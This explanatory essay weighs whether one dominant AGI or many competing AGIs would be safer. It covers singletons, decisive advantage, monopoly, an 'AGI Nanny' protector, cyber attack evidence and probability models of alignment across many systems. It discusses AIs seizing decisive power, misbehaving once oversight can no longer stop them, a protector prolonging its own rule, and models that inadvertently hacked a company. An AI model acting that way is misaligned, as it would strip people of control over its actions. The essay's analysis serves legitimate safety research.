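# One Dominant AGI or Many Competing AGIs: Safety, Monopoly and Market Entry

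## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. One developer might build an AGI so much more capable than every other system that none could stop it. Or ten AGIs of similar strength might exist at once, each with a different owner, such as a company, a government or a consortium of universities. The question is which of these situations would be safer for people in general.

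Those who favour a single AGI argue that, if it does what it should, it could stop dangerous rivals and end the race to build them. Those who favour many argue that rivals limit one another's power, and that whoever owns the only AGI is a danger to everyone else. The dispute involves two fears, that an AGI may escape human control and that a few people may use an AGI they do control against everyone else. An arrangement that reduces one danger can easily increase the other.

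### AGI and alignment

There is no generally accepted definition of AGI. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper divides that standard into ten abilities from the psychology of intelligence testing, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and gives each a tenth of the total score. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, and both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. A system might therefore meet OpenAI's definition but not the paper's, if it outperformed humans at most economically valuable work but could not store new long-term memories.

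The lack of an agreed test became awkward in September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither gave a definition or a threshold.

The exact threshold for AGI matters less than one might expect in the choice between one AGI and many. A single AI with the abilities of one educated adult would not dominate anyone. An AGI becomes formidable when its owner can run a great many copies of it, or when it keeps improving until it is superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any human. The safety arguments are mostly about systems with that kind of advantage over everyone else.

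An AGI is *aligned* if it reliably pursues what its designers or users intend, so calling an AGI aligned requires specifying whose intentions it pursues. An AGI that faithfully carries out a dictator's wishes is aligned with the dictator but may leave the dictator's subjects worse off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) separates the control problem, which is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend, from the political problem, which is how to get the people and institutions that such systems empower to use them for the common good.

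### Singletons, poles and decisive leads

Much of the debate's vocabulary also comes from Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A superintelligent machine, a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could fill this role. So could a moral code that tells its followers to favour one another, if enough people adopted it that the rest had good reason to join. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach.

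According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems. The standard example is an arms race, in which every side would gain if all of them stopped but no side dares to stop alone. Bostrom wrote that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and could contain an enormous variety of agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. Ten governments with an AGI each could therefore form a singleton by making an agreement that none of them could break, even though there would still be ten AGIs.

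Other writers use the word more narrowly. *What is an AI singleton?*, a page on the website of an AI safety textbook, uses "AI singleton" only for an AI that gains decisive and lasting power over all other AIs and all humans. An objection to such an AI may not apply to a treaty, though both are singletons in Bostrom's sense.

The terms *unipolar* and *multipolar* come from the study of international relations, where a system is unipolar, bipolar or multipolar depending on whether it has one, two, or more than two centres of power. Some people call any system with more than one centre multipolar, according to an entry on the EA Forum (2021), a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. In AI, a unipolar outcome is one in which a single AGI shapes the future, and a multipolar outcome is one in which several AGIs of comparable power do. If one of ten AGIs had almost all of the world's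 computing capacity, the outcome would therefore be effectively unipolar.

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) set the threshold at complete world domination. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, proposed a stricter reading, on which the leader must have an effective answer to every move its opponents could make. According to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, the advantage also depends on the period, since a technology that would have let its holder conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little now. Domination requires more than the power to destroy, because a state that could ruin every foreign city might still be unable to rule any of them.

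There is no undisputed historical example. In KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a session of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant suggested the Spanish conquests in America, in which Cortés and Pizarro overthrew large empires with a few hundred men. Others answered that European diseases had contributed and that local rebels had joined the Spaniards in large numbers. The same participant also suggested the American lead in atomic bombs just after the Second World War. A sceptic replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so it was unlikely to collapse after losing a few cities. KatjaGrace thought American domination plausible, but noted that the United States was already a large fraction of the world and that a small group inside the bomb project would have found it hard to take over the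 same way. Similarly, a technical lead in AGI that would be decisive for a great power might not be enough for a start-up.

A balance among several AGIs may or may not last. Ten equal AGIs on a given day would be compatible with either of two scenarios that Takahashi describes. In his "multipolar" scenario, one system could in principle gain a decisive advantage, but treaties or the manoeuvres of other agents hold it back, so a singleton may still emerge later. In his "ecosystem" scenario, performance levels off before any system can gain such an advantage. Many AIs then depend on one another, and people depend on all of them so heavily that nobody can switch the network off.

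### Four different counts

"One AGI or many" can refer to the number of systems in operation, designs behind them, developers who build them, or people or bodies in control. These numbers can differ. In the table, an *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

| Case | Systems | Designs | Developers | In control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company runs a million copies of one model | A million | One | One | One company |
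| Thousands of groups modify one open-weight model | Thousands or more | One, with variations | One for the original, thousands for the changes | Thousands of groups |
| Many states jointly own a laboratory that runs one AGI | One | One | One | Many states |

The company with a million copies has many AGIs, but they give little protection against a hidden flaw in the model, so for this purpose they count as one. Bostrom observed that AIs copied from the same template may all contain the same flaw in their controls. Engineers call it *correlated failure* when several systems go wrong together because they share a design, data or a training method.

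No single body controls the open-weight model. Each group decides what its own version is for and can change how it behaves, but every version keeps much of what the original developer trained into it. Bostrom expected openness in AI development to have similarly mixed effects. More developers would reach the front of the field, but their systems would be more alike because laboratories would reuse the same code and algorithms when they might otherwise have invented their own. He thought the net effect on diversity was unclear.

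The laboratory with many state owners has only one system, so who controls it depends on how the owners make decisions. Control is shared if every state must consent before the AGI acts, but the shared ownership is only a formality if one state has the casting vote. If the states fell out and each left with a copy of the model, one AGI would quickly become many, all of the same design.

A single developer could also build many AGIs on purpose. Bostrom thought that if having many AIs did help with control, one developer might be better able than several rivals to keep them equally strong. But one developer's AIs would probably be more alike than those of independent laboratories, and the developer would have little reason to give any of them goals different from its own.

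Writers do not always say which count they mean. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay in favour of many AIs, uses "unipolar" to describe an organisation and warns about corruption and infighting among its leaders. In *What is an AI singleton?*, the single power is a machine. A reader who confuses the two will mistake an argument about bad directors for one about bad software. Readers can avoid this by asking what each argument depends on. The claim that AGIs would catch one another's errors depends on the number of designs, the claim that haste makes AGI dangerous depends on the number of developers, and the fear of tyranny depends on who is in control.

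### Monopoly, entry and foreclosure

A *monopoly* is a market with one seller. A monopolist has much less power than a singleton. The only company that sold AGI services could charge high prices and turn customers away, but a government could still tax it, regulate it, break it up or seize it. A singleton has no higher authority or rival that could do any of these things. A singleton can also exist without a monopoly, since a democratic world republic would be a singleton even if fifty AI companies competed under its laws.

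A monopoly could still lead to a singleton. *What is an AI singleton?* lists a monopoly over AI development among the factors that make a singleton more likely, along with rapid gains in AI capability and incentives to seize power. A monopolist whose product could outwit the police, the courts and the army could also escape government control if it chose to.

How long a monopoly lasts depends largely on *entry*, which happens when a new firm or project starts to compete with those already in the market. A company that wants to build an AGI needs computing power, data, skilled researchers and enough money to operate until its first revenue, and it will normally enter only if it expects to earn back what it spends. A firm can also enter a market for AI products without building an AGI. For example, it could rent access to someone else's model and use it to sell legal advice, competing with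 law firms.

*Foreclosure* means making entry unprofitable or impossible for rivals, whether or not that was the aim. A leading firm can foreclose a market deliberately, for instance by signing exclusive contracts for all the chips a rival would need. It can also do so unintentionally, by offering a product so good and so cheap that a newcomer could never recover its costs. The leader in Bostrom's note has a harsher option, coercion, which means using its technological superiority to prevent rivals from catching up, even those that do not care about profit.

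### How the question arose

Bostrom first published informal remarks on the singleton in 2002 and described its possible benefits and dangers in the 2005 note. A good singleton could prevent arms races, but a bad one would ruin a whole civilisation, because there would be no healthier society outside it to overtake it, intervene or take in its emigrants. He thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton of some kind.

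The commercial side of the question came up in 2012 on LessWrong, a web forum where people have long discussed the dangers of AI. Two investors, Good Ventures and Founders Fund, had just put $15 million into Vicarious, an AGI start-up. The thread *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race* opened with a scenario in which this investment set off $450 million of similar projects over ten years, enough to pay for about 1,500 person-years of basic AGI research with no strong incentive for safety. One participant replied that this was small beside the roughly 150,000 person-years that had probably gone into AI already. Others proposed remedies, including patents and a programmers' strike, and one suggested a free, open-source AGI that would leave businesses little reason to build their own.

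Three years later the case for many AGIs had well-funded support. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, said that the best defence against the misuse of AI was to put it in the hands of as many people as possible. Bostrom quoted this remark as one of the motives for creating the company.

In late 2026 several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are close together at the frontier, and none has a monopoly. The International AI Safety Report (2025) put the lag of open-weight models behind the leading closed models at less than a year. OpenAI's *Our principles* (2026) expects that the company will sometimes have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before it goes further.

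## The argument that one aligned AGI would protect against all others

Supporters of a single dominant AGI want it mainly for protection against dangerous rivals. Written out in full, their argument has five premises:

1. Some later AGI will be misaligned, or somebody will misuse it.
2. One such system could do irreversible harm.
3. An aligned AGI with a large enough lead could prevent this.
4. Its makers can align the first AGI that becomes dominant.
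5. That AGI would use its power only to prevent such harm.

If all five premises are true, the world is safer with that AGI in charge than with several in competition. "Aligned" here has to mean aligned with people in general, not just with the AGI's owner. Each premise can be plausible and the conclusion still doubtful, because the argument fails if any one of them is false.

### Whether a dangerous AGI will appear

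The claim that some later AGI will be dangerous is easy to accept because a single such system, built by anyone at any time, would make it true. Bostrom expected that if enough developers came near the front of the field, at least one would be willing to build a superintelligence without adequate safeguards.

Even a developer that wants to avoid harm may cause it. In July 2026 models from OpenAI inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner. An AGI with a similar fault and much greater abilities would be far harder to stop.

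*Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) describes Mark Waser's view that greater intelligence brings greater cooperation, and that friendly AI is therefore almost inevitable. It also describes the opposite view of Hugo de Garis, who thought friendly AI essentially impossible and pointed to the way humans exploit less intelligent creatures. Even if Waser was right, misuse would remain possible, because an AGI that cooperated readily might cooperate with a murderer.

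A better objection concerns the people who would misuse an AGI. Goertzel and Pitt observe that many terrorist groups exist and that knowledge about many very dangerous technologies is openly available, yet the groups make little use of it. Few of the groups' members can turn published science into a working system. This has protected everyone so far, though Goertzel and Pitt admit that nobody can measure how much. An AGI could supply the skill that these groups lack.

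Governments might also prevent the danger by banning AGI before anyone builds it. Goertzel and Pitt thought this very unlikely. Countries that ignored a ban would gain an advantage over those that obeyed it, and officials would struggle to distinguish AGI research from the ordinary AI that banks, armies and search engines rely on. A ban that some countries secretly broke might even be worse than none, because it would move the work to places with less concern for ethics.

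### Whether one system could do irreversible harm

A world with many AGIs could survive a few bad ones if the others could contain the damage. Their ability to do so depends on the *offence-defence balance*, which is how hard it is to attack with a technology compared with defending against it. Bostrom argues that at some level of technology, attack may become much easier than defence, and gives the example of an engineered microbe.

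Suppose biotechnology advances until anyone with modest means can design a microorganism that would devastate the natural environment if released even once, while protecting the environment against it remains prohibitively expensive. In a world with many independent centres of power, somebody will probably release one eventually, whether by accident, in a war, during an attempt at blackmail, or because they want the world to end. Each additional group with access to the technology makes a release more likely.

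Bostrom suggests that even if defence turns out to be cheap in biology, attack may still have the advantage in cyberwarfare, drone weapons, molecular nanotechnology or something that only a superintelligence would invent. The more technologies people develop, the more likely it is that one of them strongly favours destruction.

Bostrom's argument rests on the possibility of such a technology, and he offers no evidence that one exists. Even if an AGI able to design the microbe could also help design a remedy, the remedy would have to be manufactured and spread through forests and oceans while the microbe was already multiplying, so defenders with an equally intelligent AGI could still fail.

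Cyber security offers the most evidence about whether AI favours attack or defence, and in 2026 there was evidence for both. In December the British government's AI Security Institute reported tests on its hardest simulated company network in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The network had strong security controls, and its designers had not planted a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it without human help in every completed run, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt. No model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until Claude Mythos Preview did so in April.

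These results show how fast the ability to attack has grown, but they don't compare attack and defence fairly. The AI Security Institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A real company might notice the intruder and respond, perhaps with an AI of its own.

The evidence on the defenders' side comes from counts of known software flaws. By 13 November 2026 the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published that year, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), against 48,150 in the whole of 2025 by another count. VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to people searching code with AI. Attackers had exploited only about 1.4% of the flaws, and that share had remained stable. In July a VulnCheck researcher said in Poireault's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities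 Exploited in the Wild* (2026) that AI had so far been more useful for finding flaws than for exploiting them.

If the total number of flaws doubles and the share exploited stays the same, attackers are exploiting twice as many, so a stable share can still mean more danger. The share is also a poor measure of danger because more organisations may now register flaws, which raises the total for reasons unrelated to attacks. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software flaws, does not calculate the share, partly for this reason.

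Direct counts of attacks are more worrying. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported that Google's researchers had found 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The researchers thought attackers might be using AI to study newly published patches and work out how to attack anyone who had not installed them. Speed matters a great deal in this kind of attack. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, reported that VulnCheck had placed decoy copies of a medical records program online in seven countries. Attackers began to exploit five newly registered flaws in them within 24 hours.

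Defence can also be expensive and disruptive. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to repair flaws an AI had found, according to *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026), and a series of outages at companies and government agencies in November suggested that hurried repairs were breaking things. Still, a program contains a limited number of flaws, and each repair removes one for good. AI companies and others made this point in an August letter quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). They expected more AI attacks but also saw a "defenders' window" in which to fix weaknesses that had built up over many years.

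The cyber evidence supports part of the premise. A single AI system can now do things that recently required a skilled team, and attackers sometimes move faster than defenders. But organisations can reverse most damage to software, unlike damage to an ecosystem, by restoring files from backups and repairing the flaw. The claim that one system could do irreversible harm therefore depends mostly on technologies that do not yet exist or that nobody has dared to test.

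Bostrom's conclusion is also too broad to favor a dominant AGI over other institutions. He concludes that some institution capable of firm global coordination may be desirable, and adds that this may be easier to achieve if few parties have advanced AI at first. A treaty with strict inspections would be such an institution, so someone who accepts his argument about the microbe still needs a separate reason to prefer an AGI.

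### Whether one project could get far enough ahead

The usual argument that one aligned AGI would protect against all others is that it could act much faster than any treaty organisation. To protect everyone, however, it would need a large enough lead over all its rivals to stop them. In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, and the economist Robin Hanson debated at length on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether any project could gain such a lead.

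Yudkowsky expected an AI to improve its own design at some point, then use its greater intelligence to improve it again. This could let a small project overtake the rest of the world, perhaps within days or weeks. He cited the human brain as evidence that modest changes in a mind can have enormous effects. A relatively short period of evolution separates it from a chimpanzee's, but it has given humans control of the planet.

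Hanson replied that useful inventions usually come in many small pieces from many different places. A firm that makes one discovery still depends on thousands made elsewhere, and its rivals can buy or copy that discovery, or make it themselves. Farming and industry each made the world economy grow much faster, yet neither allowed one village or factory to outgrow everyone else put together. He expected AI to speed up the whole economy in a similar way.

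Bostrom's *Superintelligence* argues that whether one project gets far ahead of the others depends on how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence. If this took hours or days, the first project to begin would probably finish before any other started. If it took decades, several projects would probably advance together. If it took months or years, Bostrom thought either outcome was possible.

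The faster AI progresses, the larger the advantage a given head start provides. Suppose that all projects follow the same path and that their capability, however measured, doubles every *d* weeks. A project that is *L* weeks ahead is then 2^(L/d) times as capable as the next one. With a lead of 13 weeks, the leader is about 19% more capable than its rival if the doubling time is one year, and 8,192 times as capable if it is one week. This ratio shrinks if progress slows as systems improve and grows if progress accelerates.

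Secrecy also affects the size of the lead. Bostrom offers a model that he calls too simple to be realistic. In it, building an AI requires *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. A lone researcher who works for *y* years has a probability p = 1 − e^(−ry) of finding a particular idea and p^k of finding all *k*. For a group of *n* researchers who share their results, these probabilities are q = 1 − e^(−rny) and q^k.

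With three key ideas, a rate of 0.1 per year and one year of work, the lone researcher has a 0.09% chance of success and a group of ten has a 25% chance. The group is ten times as large but almost 300 times as likely to succeed. If two of the ideas are already public, the chances are 9.5% and 63%, so the group is less than seven times as likely to succeed. A large, secretive project could therefore get far ahead of small rivals, but its advantage would shrink quickly as ideas leaked out, and Hanson's side of the debate relies on such leaks.

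An AI may be able to turn a lead into power more efficiently than a company can. Wu's (2022) student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, summarises Bostrom's argument for this. As a human organisation grows, more of its members pursue private interests, messages pass through more layers of management, and disloyal employees may sell its secrets. The parts of an AI can all share one goal, so the AI could expand without these problems.

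Wu answers that preventing theft does not prevent rivals from making the same discovery themselves. Turning a discovery into power also takes time. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first atomic bomb did not explode until July 1945. During that time, rivals need only learn to resist, which is usually quicker than learning to dominate. This reply is persuasive if the interval lasts for years, but an AGI that could do years of engineering in a week would leave rivals little time.

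In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both had made their discoveries "in recent months" while testing unreleased models, and neither had published its findings for the other to copy. This is evidence that rival developers can reach a dangerous result independently at about the same time.

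The evidence is limited because Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the exact dates and did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses. The gap between the discoveries may have been days or months. Similar results are also less surprising from two American companies that build similar systems. Still, the case counts against the idea that one project will normally be the only one to have its most dangerous knowledge. If the leader in AGI had a similarly short lead, it would have to disable its rivals almost at once or lose the chance.

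Yudkowsky could reply that neither company's AI had yet begun to improve itself as fast as he had in mind. The narrow gap between today's developers therefore supports Hanson's view but does not refute Yudkowsky's. It shows how AI progresses while people still set much of the pace, and a lead of a few weeks could become decisive if that changed.

A protector would also have to find every dangerous project. Goertzel and Pitt saw a similar difficulty in enforcing a ban, because foreign governments can detect a nuclear test from its physical effects, but a secret AGI project might leave no such trace. The protector could watch computing power instead of research. Large data centres are difficult to hide, and Bostrom thought that governments could control computing power to some extent. This would work only while AGI required a great deal of computing power. If someone later found a way to build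 an AGI on a few ordinary computers, the protector would have to watch almost everyone.

The microbe example raises the same problem. If an attack cannot be stopped once it has begun, the aligned AGI must prevent anyone from preparing it. Such attacks are a strong reason to want protection, but protection against them would have to be very intrusive.

### Whether its makers can align the first dominant AGI

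The argument so far depends on the protector being aligned. If it is misaligned, its lead over other AGIs would make a disaster almost impossible to stop.

Yudkowsky discussed building an AGI whose makers could prove it friendly, either mathematically or by very tight reasoning. Goertzel and Pitt doubt that this is possible. The proof would probably require major advances in several branches of mathematics. It would also require an exact definition of friendliness, which moral philosophers have failed to supply, and perhaps an exact description of the physical world in which the AGI acts. Goertzel and Pitt think people can at best make friendliness more likely, for example by giving an AGI a stable set of explicit goals and plenty of moral instruction from humans.

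A defender of the protector argument can accept this, since people routinely rely on technology without mathematical proof that it is safe. But engineers usually make technology safe by learning from accidents. With many AGIs of moderate power, people might survive a failure and build the next system better, whereas a dominant AGI that went wrong might prevent them from trying again.

The AGI's makers could practise on weaker systems first. This would help, but an AI that cannot overpower its makers may behave well because misbehaviour would fail, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do once misbehaviour could succeed. The decisive test would come only when the AGI was already dominant.

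The claim that the first dominant AGI can be aligned is also in tension with the claim that later ones will be dangerous. If alignment is easy, almost everyone will manage it, and the main remaining threat is misuse. If it is extremely hard, the first AGI will probably be misaligned too. The argument works best if alignment is hard enough that a careless or hurried team will fail, but a careful team with enough time can succeed.

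That middle case is quite plausible, as many technologies are safe in expert hands and dangerous in others. But it requires the careful team to build AGI first. A dominant AGI is supposed to end the race between projects, but the race may determine which AGI becomes dominant, because a project that spends months on safety may lose its lead to one that does not.

### Whether it would use its power only for protection

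The most detailed proposal for a protector with a limited task is Goertzel and Pitt's "AGI Nanny", an AGI with at least human intelligence and great power to watch and police the human world, but no desire to copy or radically redesign itself. People could continue most science and technology. The Nanny would forcibly stop any work that seemed likely to produce highly advanced AGI too early, as well as other technologies that might suddenly transform the world, such as molecular nanotechnology and radical enhancement of the human brain.

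The Nanny's rule would be temporary. Once people understood the design and ethics of AGI well enough, it would give up control and let them build more advanced systems. Goertzel and Pitt saw no reason in principle why this could not succeed. If an AGI had explicit goals, they could include the Nanny's task and its limits.

Goertzel and Pitt were nonetheless unsure about the plan. They asked how the Nanny could come to power ethically, but did not answer. Its makers could install it by force, but that would impose a ruler on billions of people who had not agreed. Waiting for every government to consent might let a rival finish a dangerous AGI first. An international treaty could give the Nanny legitimate authority, but they expected agreements about AGI to move much more slowly than the technology.

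Their other main worry was that the Nanny might behave unpredictably despite its makers' best efforts. They acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that other processes in an AGI may lead it to act against the goals explicitly written into it. They advise against copying human motivation too closely, partly because people with great power and no oversight often abuse that power. A Nanny without ambition or greed might avoid such abuse but still make a disastrous mistake about which research is dangerous.

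The Nanny may also be no easier to build than the AGIs it is meant to prevent. Goertzel and Pitt thought similar technology might produce either. They imagined two teams working from separate copies of the same open code, one trying to build a Nanny and the other rushing to build a rapidly self-improving AGI. Publishing the Nanny team's work could therefore help the other team.

The limits that make the Nanny less threatening would also make it weaker. If it does not redesign itself, a hidden rival that does may eventually overtake it, so it has to find every such rival early. Its makers could let it improve itself to stay ahead, but then they would be less sure that it would keep its original purpose.

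Somebody also has to decide when people understand AGI well enough for the Nanny's rule to end. If the Nanny decides, it can prolong its rule by setting a high standard, even with good intentions. If its makers decide, they can keep controlling everyone else's research for as long as they like, and could abuse that power. A fixed date would avoid both problems but might arrive before people were ready.

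Even the ideal Nanny would stop dangerous AGIs and also restrict nanotechnology and brain enhancement, because any powerful technology could threaten the people it protects. This suggests that "only for protection" is a weak limit unless someone specifies what the protector may do and who can overrule it.

### Uncontrolled copying and the erosion of values

Bostrom gives two further reasons for a singleton. Both concern what ordinary competition might do to a world full of AIs, even if no one attacks anyone.

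One is the uncontrolled copying of digital workers, which are AIs that do paid work. Copying one costs little, and owners will keep making copies as long as each new one earns more than it costs to run. Suppose electricity and hardware cost $1 an hour and the work sells for $30 an hour. The first copies are very profitable, so owners make more. As the supply of work grows, its price falls until another copy would earn only $1 an hour, leaving no profit.

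At that point every worker has to work as hard as it can just to pay for its own operation. Economists call a similar condition in human societies Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued that population tends to grow until people have only enough to survive. If digital minds can suffer, an enormous number of them could live very badly. People who sold the same kind of work would be paid the same low price.

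One country could pass laws to protect digital workers, but Bostrom points out that their owners could move them abroad almost instantly, since software crosses borders more easily than people do. The country would lose the business without helping the workers. A singleton could prevent this by enforcing one rule everywhere. This argument depends on whether digital minds have any welfare to protect, which is still an open question. A global agreement on labour standards for AI could solve the problem without a dominant AGI, if enough countries enforced it.

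The other reason is that competition can erode values. Bostrom doubts that the programs best able to survive and spread in an advanced economy would also be the happiest or the most morally valuable. Kindness, leisure and art take resources that a competitor could use for growth. If nobody can restrain the competition, the AIs and organisations that care least about such things may come to own almost everything, without anyone having chosen that result.

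A small difference in growth rates can eventually give one group of AIs almost all the wealth. Suppose that two groups begin with equal wealth. One reinvests everything and grows by 10% a year, while the other spends a little on human welfare and grows by 9%. After 100 years the second group owns about 29% of their combined wealth, and after 500 years about 1%. It has grown richer the whole time, but its influence over the future has almost disappeared. In an economy that grew much faster, the same thing could happen within a few years.

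The same pressure could weaken efforts to keep AIs aligned. If each new design requires new safety work, owners who wait for that work will fall behind those who use the design immediately, and this will happen each time. A singleton could make all owners wait until the safety work is done.

The generous group could defend itself by copying the other group's strategy, reinvesting everything now and helping people later, when it is much richer. This would preserve its influence, provided it still cared about people after centuries of not helping them. It would do little for the people who needed help in the meantime.

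A singleton could avoid the problem by taxing growth and protecting whatever its members valued. But it could protect bad values from competition as well as good ones. If it took control before people had corrected their worst moral mistakes, it might preserve those mistakes for as long as it lasted, with no outside pressure of the kind that helped to end slavery in many societies.

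## How the chance of a safe outcome changes with the number of AGIs

With a single dominant AGI, people's safety depends on one attempt at alignment. If there are several AGIs, some might be aligned even if others are not. Whether that makes people safer depends on how many of the AGIs have to be aligned, and on how often alignment fails in several of them at once.

### The ten percent thought experiment

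In the draft paper *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new AGI has a ten percent chance of sharing humanity's values. By "AGI" they mean a system that plans strategically, seeks power and improves itself if it can, so they expect any survivor to become superintelligent. In one of the two outcomes they compare, a single superintelligence defeats all the others, and there is a ten percent chance that it is aligned. In the other, a large population of superintelligences coexists, and about ten percent of them are aligned.

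Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would probably be better off with a large population of AGIs. They argue that humanity may survive if a "critical mass" of them is aligned, even if most are not. People might also keep some influence by joining a coalition of AGIs, much as small states do in international politics.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's main worry about having many AGIs is lasting conflict. If the AGIs fought one another for years, people could die as bystanders even with many AGIs on their side. They accept that if such conflict were likely enough, a single gamble on one AGI might be safer, and they call their preference for many AGIs tentative.

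Their conclusion depends on the size of the critical mass, which they do not give. Suppose there are 100 AGIs, each with an independent 10% chance of being aligned. If five aligned AGIs are enough to protect people, the chance of safety is about 98%, compared with 10% for a single AGI. If twenty are needed, the chance is about 0.2%. As the population grows, the aligned share approaches 10%, so a very large population is almost certainly safe if the critical mass is less than 10% of the population and almost certainly unsafe if it is more.

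A commenter on the draft thought that expecting a mix of aligned and misaligned AGIs was too optimistic. The chance of success may rise steeply, from almost zero to almost one, as alignment methods improve. Developers with similar methods would then nearly all succeed or nearly all fail. On this view, a ten percent chance of alignment means a ten percent chance that every AGI is aligned and a ninety percent chance that none is, so a hundred AGIs are no safer than one.

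The commenter accepted that a mixture might arise because some developers are more careful than others, but doubted that a careless laboratory would adopt the safeguards Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend. The commenter also suggested that AGIs might make agreements they were unable to break, and so effectively become a singleton.

### How many have to be aligned

Some simple formulas, which are illustrative and do not come from *The Polarity Problem*, show how much the chance of a safe outcome depends on the standard for safety. Suppose there are *n* AGIs, each aligned with people in general with probability *p*, independently of the others.

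- If every AGI must be aligned, the chance of safety is p^n.
- If one aligned AGI is enough to defend everyone, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)^n.
- If a majority must be aligned and *n* is odd, the chance is the sum of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) for every *k* from (n + 1)/2 to *n*. Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* AGIs out of *n*.

Every AGI must be aligned if any one of them could do irreversible harm before the others stopped it, as with Bostrom's engineered microbe. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) makes this assumption when it warns that "one rogue agent or actor could jeopardize everyone". One aligned AGI is enough only if defence is easy enough for that AGI to protect people from all the others. Requiring a majority to be aligned is reasonable if the AGIs are about equally strong and the larger side wins.

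The table gives the results for one AGI and for five.

| Chance that each AGI is aligned | One AGI | Five, all must be aligned | Five, one is enough | Five, a majority must be aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.99999 | 0.991 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.41 | 0.009 |

If safety requires every AGI to be aligned, each additional AGI lowers the chance of a safe outcome. With five AGIs, each with a 90% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is misaligned would be about 41%. Even if each had a 99% chance of being aligned, the chance that all of them were would fall below one half when the 69th arrived.

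If one safe AGI is enough for a safe outcome, each additional AGI makes that outcome more likely. With five AGIs, each with an independent ten percent chance of being safe, a safe outcome is about four times as likely as with one, although disaster is still more likely than not. It takes seven to raise the chance of a safe outcome above one half.

Under majority rule, adding AGIs makes a safe outcome more likely only when *p* is greater than one half. When two AGIs join an existing one, they change the outcome only if both differ from it in alignment. They make an unsafe outcome safe if the first is misaligned and both newcomers are aligned, which has probability (1 − p) × p². They make a safe outcome unsafe if the first is aligned and both newcomers are misaligned, which has probability p × (1 − p)². The chance of safety therefore changes by p(1 − p)(2p − 1), which is positive when *p* is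 above one half and negative when it is below. With *p* at 0.9, the two probabilities are 8.1% and 0.9%, so the chance of safety rises from 90% to 97.2%.

The same reasoning underlies the Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting. If jurors vote independently and each is more likely than not to be right, a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict, and a very large one is almost certain to. If each juror is more likely to be wrong than right, a larger jury is less likely to reach the right verdict.

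Someone who thinks alignment will probably fail cannot defend having many AGIs by arguing that most of them will be aligned. If each AGI has a ten percent chance of being aligned, having many is safer than having one only if a small aligned minority can protect everyone.

### When AGIs share one fate

Real AGIs would not be independent. Developers read the same research, hire from the same small group of people and train their models on much of the same text. They also have reason to copy what has already worked, because a failed attempt at a frontier model is very expensive.

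As another simple illustration of this, suppose that with probability *r* the AGIs are either all aligned, with probability *p*, or all misaligned. Otherwise, they are independent. The chance of safety is then r × p + (1 − r) × (the chance of safety for independent AGIs). In this model, *r* is also the statistical correlation between any two of the AGIs.

With five AGIs, *p* at 0.9 and *r* at 0.5, the chance of safety if all must be aligned is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.59, or about 0.745. This is higher than the 0.59 for independent AGIs, because there are fewer separate chances for something to go wrong, but lower than the 0.9 for a single AGI.

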